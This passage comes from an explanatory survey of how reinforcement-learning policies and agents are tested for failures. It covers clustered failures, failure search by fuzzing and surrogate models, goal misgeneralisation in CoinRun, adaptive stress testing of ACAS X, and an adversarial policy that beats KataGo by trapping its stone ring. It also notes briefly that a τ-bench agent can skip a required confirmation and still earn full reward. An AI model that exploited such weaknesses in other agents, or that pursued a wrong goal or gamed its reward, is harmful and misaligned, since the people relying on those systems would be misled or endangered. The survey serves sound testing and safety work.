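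High support doesn't guarantee success, because a policy can enter the goal from every neighbouring cell but get stuck in a loop when it starts further away. The 453 pairs with full support had a mean success rate of 0.915, and four of them still counted as failures.

The successor map can then show the kind of failure. Dash drew 7,760 maps across five settings, including a larger grid, a grid with walls and a different learning rule. In 54% of them, a single wrong attractor captured at least half the grid and more cells than the goal. In about a quarter, several basins divided the grid. The goal captured at least three quarters of the grid in only 17%.

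The study has two important limits. First, anyone who saw the mean of 0.44 would already know that the policies were poor, so the experiments don't test whether local support would identify the rare failures that a high average hides, such as those of a policy that succeeds 99% of the time. Second, the method needs a small, deterministic world in which a computer can list every cell and its neighbours. If the policy sometimes moved at random, it could reach a goal that none of the arrows pointed to.

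A weaker version of the idea may still be useful elsewhere. If every success requires a certain step, such as a robot grasping an object before placing it, a tester can check that step directly.

### Clustered and scattered failures

When there are too many inputs to list but a few numbers describe each one, a tester can plot the failures and look for patterns. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) did this for three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and driving a car out of a valley by building up momentum. Each input was a starting condition, such as the car's position and speed. They trained three policies per task, using eight algorithms in all, and tested each policy on up to 100,000 starting conditions.

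Some failures formed clusters that filled whole regions of the plot, while others were isolated points. The clusters tended to be where the task is hardest, and they recurred across policies trained with different algorithms on the same task. This suggests that the task, or something else the training runs shared, causes them, so switching algorithms may not remove them. The isolated failures were outside these difficult regions.

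Unlike Dash's policies, some of the policies in this study had very high averages. In a related experiment on the same three tasks, Lin and colleagues used only policies that failed on fewer than 500 of 100,000 random starts, and the three they chose failed on 226, 164 and 56. In the car task, the failures clustered near position −0.3 and speed zero. The researchers had expected the hardest starts to be near −0.5, at the bottom of the valley, so a tester who looked only there could have missed the failures.

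They also confirmed that the hardest starting conditions were solvable. But they ran every test with the same random seed, so some of the failures might not recur with a different one. An isolated point may also be part of a cluster too small for the test to show. More tests near the point would settle this.

A cluster of failures is easier to deal with than the same number of isolated ones. The developer can describe the cluster in one sentence, add similar inputs to the training set, or hand such inputs to another system. They can also predict failures on untested inputs. They have to find isolated failures one by one.

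Plots aren't useful when inputs have many dimensions. Lin and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid robot whose starting position takes 47 numbers to describe, but didn't look for failure patterns there. Even two values for each number would give about 140 trillion combinations.

Prompts and office tasks have no natural coordinates, so a tester has to compare them by features such as length, subject or number of steps. For example, Yao and colleagues found lower success rates on shop tasks that require more database changes.

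With few failures and many features, some patterns will appear by chance. Suppose a tester has five confirmed failures and checks 20 unrelated features, each present in half of all inputs. There is a 47% chance that all five failures share at least one feature. To check whether a pattern is real, the tester can write new inputs with and without the feature and compare the success rates.

### Finding and reporting the cause

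A shared feature shows where a policy fails but not what it does wrong, so someone has to read or watch the episodes. Yao and colleagues ran the gpt-4o agent once on each of the 115 shop tasks and read the 40 failures. Typing errors or ambiguities in the tasks caused four of them. In more than half of the other 36, the agent entered wrong details or gave the customer wrong information. In about a quarter, it made a wrong decision, such as exchanging one item first when the shop's rules allow only one exchange per order. In the rest, it completed only part of a request.

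With one attempt per task, these 40 failures are a mixture of complete failures and occasional slips. To find the cause of a complete failure, a tester should read several failed episodes on the same input and check whether they go wrong at the same point.

The tester can then check the suspected cause by changing it. Yao and colleagues suspected that agents had trouble following the company's rules, so they removed the rules from the prompt. The gpt-4o agent's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. The agent apparently relied mostly on common sense for the shop tasks, which would explain mistakes where the shop's rules are unusual.

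Reading some successful episodes can also reveal failures. τ-bench mainly checks the final database, so an agent that breaks the rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm can still get full reward.

For physical robots, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers report the types of failure, how often each occurs, and a description with images or video. They also recommend writing detailed success criteria before the test. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip over the empty cup while putting it down, two considered this a failure and one a success.

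Another recommendation is to fill in a checklist of the task's stages during each attempt. In one test, two robot arms had to pick up spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One policy completed the task in only four of 23 attempts. The checklist showed that it flipped the pancake every time but managed the next stage, picking the pancake up, in only five attempts.

Breaking results down by starting position can also prevent a wrong comparison. In the shirt-folding test, one policy succeeded in 72% of its 25 attempts and another in 80%. All of their failures came from the same two of the five starting positions. If each policy had been tested on a different mix of positions, one could have looked far better than the other.

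Kress-Gazit and colleagues also give a full example of a failure report. Two policies had to put an energy bar on a tray, with two attempts from each of ten starting positions.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Positions where both attempts failed | 4 and 6 | 2, 6 and 9 |
| Positions where one attempt failed | 7, 8 and 9 | none |
| Most common problem | failing to grasp the bar or dropping it (6 of 7 failures) | not putting the bar on the tray after picking it up (6 of 6 failures) |

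The policies have almost the same totals but need different fixes. Policy A needs a better grasp, while policy B picked up the bar in all 20 attempts and needs to learn where to put it. With only two attempts per position, two failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, so the researchers would need more attempts from positions 2, 4, 6 and 9 to find out which positions always lead to failure.

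## Searching for inputs on which a policy fails

A fixed list of inputs can reveal failures only on those inputs, and it covers only a tiny part of a large input space. Ten starting positions may be enough to compare two robot policies, but an object such as an energy bar can lie anywhere on a table and at any angle. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses 66 numbers to describe one input for the driving simulator CARLA, including the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

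Testing a policy on random inputs finds rare failures slowly. Suppose a policy always fails on one input in 100,000 and always succeeds on the rest. A test on 1,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of finding no failures. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 300,000 episodes. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single simulator run can last tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, 300,000 episodes run one after another would take 104 days. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) warns that random testing can miss failures entirely and so lead developers to deploy unsafe policies.

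Failure search means choosing test inputs to find a failure in as few episodes as possible. Most methods use the results of earlier episodes to choose the next input.

### The search loop

A tester can treat the search as an optimisation problem. Let f(x) be a score that measures how close the policy came to failing on input x. The aim is to find an input with a high f(x), but there is no formula for f, so the tester has to run the policy to learn each value. The simplest method, hill climbing, works as follows:

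1. Choose a starting input, run the policy on it and record the score.
2. Make a small change to the input.
3. If the changed input has no solution or breaks the rules of the task, discard it and return to step 2.
4. Run the policy on the changed input and record the score.
5. If the policy fails, go to step 7. If the score is higher than before, keep the change. Otherwise undo it.
6. Return to step 2, unless the budget of episodes has run out.
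7. Run fresh episodes on the failing input to confirm the failure.

In an invented example, a policy has 10 steps to get from the top left corner of a four-by-four grid to the goal in the bottom right. It starts facing east and follows the wall on its right. At each step it takes the first unblocked direction, in the order right, straight ahead, left, back. The score is the number of steps it takes, and each change to the grid blocks one more cell.

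| Round | Newly blocked cell (row, column) | Shortest route | Policy's steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 6 | starting grid |
| 1 | (4, 3) | 6 | 8 | keep |
| 2 | (3, 4) | none | not run | discard: no route to the goal |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 6 | 10 | keep |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 6 | 10 | discard: no higher score |
| 5 | (2, 3) | 6 | would need 12 | failure |

The final maze contains a single straight wall:

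```
S . . .
. . # .
. . # .
. . # G
```

The easy solution is to go along the top and down the right side. The policy goes down the left side instead, reaches the wall, comes back up and runs out of steps two cells short of the goal. Nothing in this example is random, so the policy will fail here every time. The search ran the policy only five times, but a real search would make many more useless changes.

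*Learning to Design Games* (2017) automated a similar process with a neural network that learned to design mazes of up to eight by eight cells by placing one wall at a time. Its designs exploited the weaknesses of the agent it played against. The network built broad areas with only one entrance against an agent that used depth-first search, which explores each branch to the end before turning back. This agent had to visit every cell in those areas twice.

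Hill climbing worked on the small grid because the score rose from 6 to 8 to 10 before the policy failed. If the score had been only pass or fail, rounds 1 and 3 would have looked no better than round 0. This problem arises in practice with good policies. Lin and colleagues point out that in Cart Pole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, every successful episode earns the same reward. Reward then can't guide the search until it happens to hit a failure. The tester could use a finer score, such as the largest angle the pole reached, but someone has to devise one for each task.

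If the results are partly random, the tester also has to average several episodes per input. The fresh episodes in step 7 help the tester avoid mistaking bad luck for a failure of the policy.

The same search loop works on prompts. For example, a program can change the numbers in a mathematics problem and recalculate the correct answer, so responses to the new prompt can still be checked. It's harder to find a good score to guide the search, because a wrong answer to one problem doesn't show which change would make the next problem harder.

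### Simple mazes that defeat a capable policy

Ruderman, Everett and colleagues ran an early search of this kind in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. They studied agents that navigate program-generated 3D mazes from a first-person view and, on average, perform as well as humans. The researchers altered the structure of the mazes to make the agents fail, and found some surprisingly simple mazes among those where the agents failed to reach the goal.

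Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) report in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, that random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high probability of failure, but the search found mazes where this probability was close to 1. It stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls, so it is unlikely that the agents failed because the mazes were too complicated.

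The failures also transferred between agents, even those with very different network architectures, so the most likely cause is something the agents shared, such as the kind of maze they trained on.

However, *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) notes that the search could produce mazes that the training generator couldn't. So these failures are partly failures on unfamiliar inputs, unlike those on Dash's grid.

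### Fuzzing and genetic search

Many current tools come from fuzzing, a method for testing ordinary software. A fuzzer takes a collection of valid inputs, alters them at random and feeds them to a program until something crashes. For a policy, the inputs are starting conditions, and researchers call any failed episode a crash. (Fuzzing researchers call the original inputs "seeds", which have nothing to do with training seeds.)

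Kang and colleagues describe several fuzzers, which differ mainly in how they choose the next input to alter. MDPFuzz is coverage-guided, meaning it favours tests that lead to situations unlike those in earlier tests. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of several bell-shaped clusters. CureFuzz measures how novel each test is and chooses inputs to balance novelty against the likelihood of a crash. SeqDivFuzz saves time by stopping episodes that are too similar to previous ones.

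To use these tools, a tester must be able to set the starting conditions and record what happens, but usually doesn't need the network's weights. Other methods need the weights, including some that use the network's gradients to find small changes to its observations that make good actions less likely. Kang and colleagues describe these gradient-based methods as usually slow.

A genetic search keeps a population of candidates. In each round it combines parts of the best ones, makes random changes and discards the worst. This makes it less likely than hill climbing to get stuck where every small change lowers the score. STARLA adds machine learning models to a genetic search to predict whether an episode will contain a failure, and steers the search towards such episodes. It needs data from the policy's episodes to train these models, but not access to the policy's network.

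### Predicting failures from the training log

All of these methods still run the policy on many inputs. Training has already done this, and many training programs record the starting conditions and outcome of every episode. Biagiola and Tonella's tool, INDAGO, uses this record.

INDAGO trains a small neural network to predict from the starting conditions whether the policy will fail. This network is called a surrogate because its prediction replaces a run of the simulator. INDAGO then searches for starting conditions with a high predicted probability of failure, and the tester runs the policy only on the most promising ones. In the hill-climbing version, INDAGO calculates which numbers in the input most influence the prediction and changes those.

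Biagiola and Tonella tested INDAGO on a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car. It found 50% more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues, which generates a large set of random inputs and picks those that a failure predictor ranks highest. The failing inputs were also about 78% more diverse, and the policies' behaviour on them was 74% more diverse.

INDAGO's surrogate learns only from each episode's starting conditions and final outcome. DreamTest, by Xu and colleagues, also uses the steps in between. It trains a world model, a network that predicts the policy's next observation and action, whether the episode will end, and whether it will end in failure. Given new starting conditions, the model predicts how several episodes would unfold without running the simulator or the policy.

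The score of one imaginary episode is

score = the sum over steps of (probability that the episode ends at this step) × (predicted probability of failure at this step),

and DreamTest averages this over the imaginary episodes. Suppose the model gives an episode a 20% chance of ending at step 1, 40% at step 2 and 40% at step 3. If the predicted probabilities of failure at those steps are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.02 + 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.62. The weighting is useful because the model isn't sure when the episode will end, and a car that is about to hit a wall may look fine two steps earlier.

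Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with existing surrogates on the same three kinds of task that Biagiola and Tonella used. The table shows its margin over the strongest alternative on each. The middle column uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a predictor ranks failures above successes. The last column compares the best pairing of DreamTest and a search algorithm with the best pairing for any other surrogate, given the same number of simulator runs.

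| Task | Gain in predicting failures | Gain in new failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 97% | 29% |
| Humanoid | 12% | 22% |
| Self-driving car | 39% | 79% |

On the parking task, DreamTest nearly doubled the prediction score but found only 29% more failures. This is understandable because a search needs only a few good candidates at the top of the ranking. A predictor could also double a low score and still be poor, since a random ranking has an area under the precision-recall curve of only about 0.014 when about 1.4% of inputs fail.

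### Old labels and known failures

Xu and colleagues give two warnings about tools that learn from the training log, and both affect how much earlier results are worth.

The log records whether the policy failed on an input at that point in training, but the finished policy may behave differently. When Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 of the logged parking inputs with the final policy, the outcome changed for 91 of them. This is only 2% of the inputs, but it is large relative to the number of failures, which were rare. Of the changed outcomes, 71 went from failure to success, which is roughly 60% of the recorded failures. The other 20 went from success to failure, and they make up nearly a third of the inputs on which the final policy fails. The overall failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%.

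Previous evaluations of these surrogates treated the old outcomes as correct, so a surrogate could get credit for predicting a failure that no longer existed. Xu and colleagues avoid this by rerunning the test inputs with the final policy. But DreamTest still learns from the log, where many actions come from earlier versions of the policy, so it may miss weaknesses that appeared late in training.

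INDAGO's searches start from failures recorded in the log, and its recommended version does this by default. If a recorded failure still defeats the final policy, the search can return it unchanged as a discovery. Two tools could then appear equally good because both return the same failures from the log. Xu and colleagues count only new failures for this reason.

Recorded failures are still worth testing, so a developer should rerun all of them with the finished policy before starting a search. For the parking log, which contains 5,099 episodes, that would take 132 episodes. The developer can then use the search episodes to look for unknown failures.

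### Aiming at the hard parts of a task

A tester can also choose inputs using knowledge of the task, without learning anything from the policy. Lin and colleagues do this with Prior Random Testing. They argue that the rules of a task usually show what makes it hard. Landing is harder at a higher initial speed, crossing a frozen lake is harder with more holes, and driving is harder with more vehicles on the road.

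The method also spreads out its tests, because policies sometimes fail on easy inputs after succeeding on hard ones. Suppose an input is one number between 0 and 1 and the tester has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The point furthest from all earlier tests is 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The next furthest is 0.5, which is 0.2 from its two nearest neighbours.

Finding the most isolated point is much harder when an input consists of many numbers, so the method chooses one number at a time:

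1. Find the number with the widest gap between earlier tests and choose a value in that gap.
2. Keep only the earlier tests whose value for that number is close to the chosen one.
3. Repeat with the remaining numbers, using only the tests that are left.

By default, this procedure tests the extremes of each range first. If the hardest value lies elsewhere, the tester supplies a function that maps the extremes to it. In the valley task, the hardest start is in the middle with no speed. The tester can also set how closely the tests cluster around the hard values, depending on how confident they are that those values are hard.

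The method reduced the effort needed to find a first failure by more than 50% compared with random testing. In a comparison with fuzzing, search-based and generative methods, it was among the best and produced the most diverse tests. The best policy in Lin and colleagues' study fails on 56 of 100,000 starts. Random testing needs about 1,800 episodes on average to find a failure in such a policy, so halving that number would avoid about 900 episodes.

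A tester can generate all the tests before running the policy, and can therefore run them in parallel or reuse them for the next policy. But the method depends on the tester's idea of what is hard. In the valley task, the failures clustered some distance from where Lin and colleagues expected. The simple mazes of Ruderman and colleagues would be an even worse case, because a tester who associates difficulty with complicated mazes would try them last. The method could then find them only through the even spread of its tests.

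### Comparing the fuzzers

Because each new tool tends to look best in the paper that introduces it, Kang and colleagues compared five under the same conditions: MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, a generator based on a diffusion model, and a method that searches explicitly for diverse failures. They also included random testing, which earlier studies had often left out. They deliberately chose policies that seldom fail on random inputs.

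| Task | Numbers that describe an input | Definition of failure | Failure rate on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving out of a valley | 2 | not at the top within 200 steps | 1.1% |
| Two-legged walking | 15 | a fall within 300 steps | 1.6% |
| Driving in CARLA | 66 | a collision, or not at the destination within 200 steps | 7.2% |

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks. On simple tasks, random testing found more failures, and more diverse ones, than many of the proposed tools, and it was more efficient. Guidance mattered more on the more complex tasks. Tools that alter existing inputs needed far fewer attempts per distinct failure than those that generate inputs from a learned model.

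SeqDivFuzz found more diverse failures than MDPFuzz, so the best tool depends on how the developer will use the failures. When Kang and colleagues retrained the policies on the failures, most tools' failures made the policies more robust. The largest gains came from the tools designed for diversity, probably because a policy learns little from repeated examples of the same mistake. The researchers also set aside 1,000 random inputs to check whether retraining had caused new failures on inputs that the policy used to handle.

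Kang and colleagues trained monitors to recognise inputs that lead to a crash. A monitor trained on failures found by one tool typically identified those found by another with more than 95% accuracy, so the failures from different tools had something in common.

These results apply mainly to failures that are uncommon but not very rare. Even the 1.1% policy fails on about 11 of 1,000 random inputs, and the CARLA policy fails on about seven of 100, so random testing can easily find a first failure. The comparison provides little evidence about which tool would find a failure that affects one input in 100,000, although search would help testers most with failures that rare.

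### Which failures count

A search can produce thousands of failed episodes that are of no use to the developer. Before counting a failure, the tester should check that the input is solvable and realistic, and that the failure differs from those already found.

Simple rules can exclude some unsolvable inputs. For the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella don't allow a parked car in the target space, and they limit the starting position so that the car is far enough from others to manoeuvre. But in CARLA, whether an input is solvable depends on many conditions that nobody has written down. Kang and colleagues therefore run a second policy, trained independently and chosen for its low failure rate. They count a failure only if the second policy succeeds on the same input.

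This check is strict, but it has a serious gap because it discards solvable inputs on which both policies fail. It therefore tends to miss failures that transfer between agents, like those in the maze experiment. A tester who has a model of the environment can avoid this by using a planner, a program that searches for a solution directly. The shortest-path calculation was the planner in the small grid example. Where no planner is available, a person could look at a sample of the inputs on which both policies failed.

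Researchers don't always agree on which starting states are valid, even in a toy task. In the valley task, Kang and colleagues fix the car's starting speed to exclude starts they consider invalid, such as the bottom of the valley with no speed. Lin and colleagues treat a start in the middle with no speed as the hardest version of the task, and they confirmed that their hardest starts had solutions. If Lin and colleagues are right, fixing the starting speed removes some of the most informative tests.

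Whether an input is realistic depends on where the developer will use the policy. INDAGO accepts only inputs that obey the same constraints as those in training. This guarantees that a failure isn't due to a new kind of input, but it also rules out unusual situations that may occur in use. Xu and colleagues also tested their predictor on some of these situations, including parking spaces that the policy had not seen in training and roads with more bends. A tester should set the permitted input ranges before searching, because a search tends to push inputs towards the most extreme values allowed.

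A search can count nearly identical failures as separate ones. After finding a starting position from which a car fails, for example, it can move the car by a millimetre and count another failure. To account for this, Xu and colleagues group failures by how the episodes unfold and count the groups each tool reaches. The result depends on the total number of groups, which the researcher has to choose, so they tried every number from 2 to 40. DreamTest reached the most groups in almost every case.

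Grouping failures by behaviour can produce different groups from grouping them by input. Two very different road layouts may both make a car turn too late, while a tiny change in a robot's starting position may make it fall backwards instead of forwards. A developer repairing the policy should group failures by behaviour, because one repair may fix a whole group, but a developer who wants to keep certain inputs away from the policy needs to know which inputs fail.

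### Can a search make any policy look bad?

A thorough search will probably find failures in any policy if the input space is large enough, so a developer might object that finding some proves little. All three policies that Kang and colleagues compared failed on some inputs, although the researchers had picked them for their robustness.

The objection is right that people often mistake the share of a search's tests that fail for the policy's failure rate. For example, the policy that failed on 56 of 100,000 random starts had a failure rate of 0.056%. A search that stays close to those failures might produce 500 failures in 1,000 tests. Reading this as a 50% failure rate would overestimate the true rate by a factor of almost 900.

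But a confirmed failure is real, however the tester found it. A policy that fails 50 times out of 50 on a maze most people could solve at a glance has a defect. The objection is much stronger if the search had to combine a dozen unlikely conditions to produce the failure. A tester can check whether all the conditions were needed by simplifying the input, as the DeepMind researchers did when they removed walls, and seeing whether the policy still fails.

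Searching for failures can also make comparisons between policies unfair. Suppose policies A and B each fail on 1% of inputs, and their failures are unrelated. A tester searches for failures in A, finds 100 and runs both policies on them. A succeeds on none and B on about 99, although they are equally good. The comparison is unfair in the same way when a developer retrains a policy and tests the new version only on the old version's failures. To compare policies fairly, the tester has to search each one separately with the same method and the same number of episodes.

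Kohli and colleagues warn that testing against a weak adversary gives a false sense of security. They cite image classifiers that seemed robust in weak tests but whose accuracy fell to essentially zero under stronger ones. Similarly, a developer who sees no failures after 10,000 episodes can't tell from this alone whether the policy is good or the search is poor.

A developer can check whether the search is able to find failures by testing it on a policy with a known defect. For example, they could train a driving policy without any left turns at junctions, confirm that it can't make them, and count how many episodes the search needs to find the defect. If the search doesn't find it within the episode budget, then finding nothing in the real policy is very weak evidence that the real policy has no defects. If the search does find it, the developer has some reason to trust the search, at least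 for defects that are as large and as easy to approach step by step.

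## Testing under changed conditions, disturbances and hostile opponents

Failure searches such as INDAGO vary only the starting conditions, within the limits used in training. A stress test uses harder or different conditions than ordinary evaluation does. The tester can change something that was the same on every training input, disturb the policy during an episode, or train an opponent to beat it.

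### New levels of a familiar game

A policy can perform perfectly on its training levels and still be dangerous on new ones. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained policies on five-by-five grids that each contained a goal and a lava cell. A policy earned 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava and 0 for running out of time after 50 steps. They treated a timeout as an acceptable failure and stepping into the lava as a catastrophe, but a success rate would count both equally as failures.

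The test grids came from the same generator as the training grids, but the policies had never seen them. Even after training on 1,000 grids, policies trained with DQN still walked into lava on some test grids. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made this rarer, and so did adding a blocker, a classifier that learns during training which moves lead straight into lava and then rejects them. With more than 100 training grids, however, the blocker lowered the share of new grids that the policy solved, probably because it also rejected some safe moves.

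Similar methods did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The player can take about five steps to land after jumping and can't change course in mid-air, so the policy makes the fatal decision well before the player falls. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that combining several policies also produces incoherent sequences of actions.

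The spread between five networks' estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead when the policies had trained on only ten levels. It helped less ten steps ahead, when someone might still have time to intervene.

### A feature that never varied in training

Testing a policy on new levels from the same generator can't reveal that it depends on something the generator never changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained policies on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the policies still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the policy remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which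 the policy dies or gets stuck.

Testing each training level separately could not have revealed the problem, because it would not have distinguished an ideal policy that goes to the coin from one that runs right.

| | Every training level | A level with the coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the coin | success | success |
| Runs right | success | failure, unless the coin is in its path |

The two policies have identical rows for the training levels, no matter how many levels and episodes the tester uses. Comparing training seeds wouldn't help either, because the behaviour was consistent across seeds.

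Moving the coin shows that the policy isn't pursuing it, but the policy could be either running right or running to the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested these explanations by making the wall permeable. The policy ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "run right" is the better description.

Testers can list the features that always accompanied success in training, such as the goal's position, colour and shape, and then build inputs in which those features no longer occur together. In one maze experiment, a policy that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line went to a yellow gem 89% of the time when the alternative was a red line. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the developer wanted the policy to follow colour or shape, which the training reward did not specify.

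Once the researchers knew about the problem in CoinRun, they greatly reduced the failures by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels.

### Training on levels with high regret

A developer who doesn't know which feature matters can't rely on adding the right 2% of levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training in which an even smaller share of levels call for different behaviour under the intended goal than under a substitute such as "run right". Suppose these levels make up 1% of training and returns range from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average, even if it scores zero on all of those levels. Training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore stop at this policy.

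Their alternative uses regret, which is defined for each level:

regret = best achievable return on the level − the policy's return on the level.

Minimax regret training tries to minimise a policy's largest regret on any level, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own. If the policy scores 0 on a level where 1 is achievable, its regret there is 1, however rare the level is. An unsolvable level has zero regret because no policy can do better, so the method doesn't favour such levels, whereas choosing levels by failure rate does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best possible return on any mix of the levels considered.

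Practical methods only approximate this. They keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train on those more often. In two of three maze games, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels needed about 10% of the levels to be revealing before it learned the intended goal. In the third, it needed about 1%. In one of the two games that needed 10%, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%.

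The best achievable return is hard to estimate. One estimator uses the highest return reached so far in training on the level. This worked badly in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests, because the policy rarely achieved a high return on levels with few chests. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training. When the best return was calculated exactly, the most flexible method worked at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

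If the level generator never moves the coin, a method that only replays the generated levels can't discover the problem. The generator or an editing program has to change the coin's position, and the reward has to be correct on the new levels.

### Goals left over from earlier training

A policy that trains in several stages may keep pursuing a goal from an earlier stage. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 policies to find coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal and 96 trained in two stages. They then tested every policy in 276 new environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the policy reached first across 100 episodes.

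Nothing in training required the policies to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score s and modelled the choice as

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If A scores one point more than B and two points more than C, the model predicts that the policy chooses A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. A tester may therefore be able to predict many choices from fewer tests.

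Policies tended to prefer objects that shared the training goal's shape over those that shared its colour, but the policy that chose the yellow gem did the opposite, so testers shouldn't assume that policies always favour the same feature. Policies also continued to favour features of the first goal after a second stage that rewarded something else, so testing only the final task would miss part of what they had learned. Brown and Young trained one policy per training sequence, so a difference between any two sequences may be partly due to the seed.

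### Disturbances during an episode

Sometimes the starting conditions are harmless and the failure depends on what happens next. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method:

1. The tester runs the system in a simulator, with a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn.
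2. At each time step, a search algorithm chooses the disturbance instead of leaving it to chance.
3. The algorithm receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
4. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed. If not, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the system avoided failure.
5. The algorithm repeats this many times, concentrates on promising sequences, and returns the one with the highest total.

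The total for one episode is

total = sum of log p(disturbance) + bonus for a failure, or − miss distance otherwise.

Adding log probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one failing sequence has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, and another has 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Their products are 0.05 and 0.0081, so the search ranks the first higher. Without the probabilities, the search might return a crash that no driver could avoid, such as one in which another car swerves into the policy's lane at the last moment.

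Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) explains that ACAS X chooses its instructions from cost tables that engineers compute in advance by dynamic programming. ACAS X is therefore a policy, though not a neural network that learned by trial and error. The experiment used reinforcement learning only in the search.

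The researchers drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a model based on radar records, choosing starting positions likely to lead to trouble. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search controlled how they flew when they had no instruction to follow. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

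The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 cases. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first flew sharply against the instruction, which pilots rarely do.

Testing with three aircraft found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some came from a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs, so an aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Usually this happens to only one aircraft, which stays level while the others go around it. In these cases it happened to all three, and they were all instructed to follow the same climb rate, which left them no further apart in height. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

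Random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time. The researchers chose dangerous starting positions and used the search to choose the manoeuvres, so the 18% is not the risk of flying with ACAS X. Most other manoeuvres from the same starting positions are harmless, so the near collisions found by the search count as complete failures only if the tester treats the whole sequence of disturbances as part of the input.

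Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, then searched for the reverse with the same settings. Each search covered 2,700 starting positions and returned ten sequences for each position.

| | Sequences with a near collision | Starting positions involved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS succeeds | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X succeeds | 39 | 22 |

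ACAS X is the safer system overall, but the search showed where it is weaker. It waits longer before giving instructions, which avoids unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft climb or descend fast.

The simulation had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed in the end, so it couldn't reveal failures caused by bad measurements or disobedience.

### An opponent trained to win

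In a game, the opponent is part of the input. Every ordinary game of Go starts from the same empty board, so breaking results down by starting position would produce only one group. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned mainly by playing against itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second policy, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. It trained first against older versions, then against the newest one with increasing amounts of search.

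The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by inducing it to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule that prevented such passes, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary, which let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

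KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. More visits make it stronger, but adding them was not a practical defence.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, because it has only learned to exploit a weakness in KataGo.

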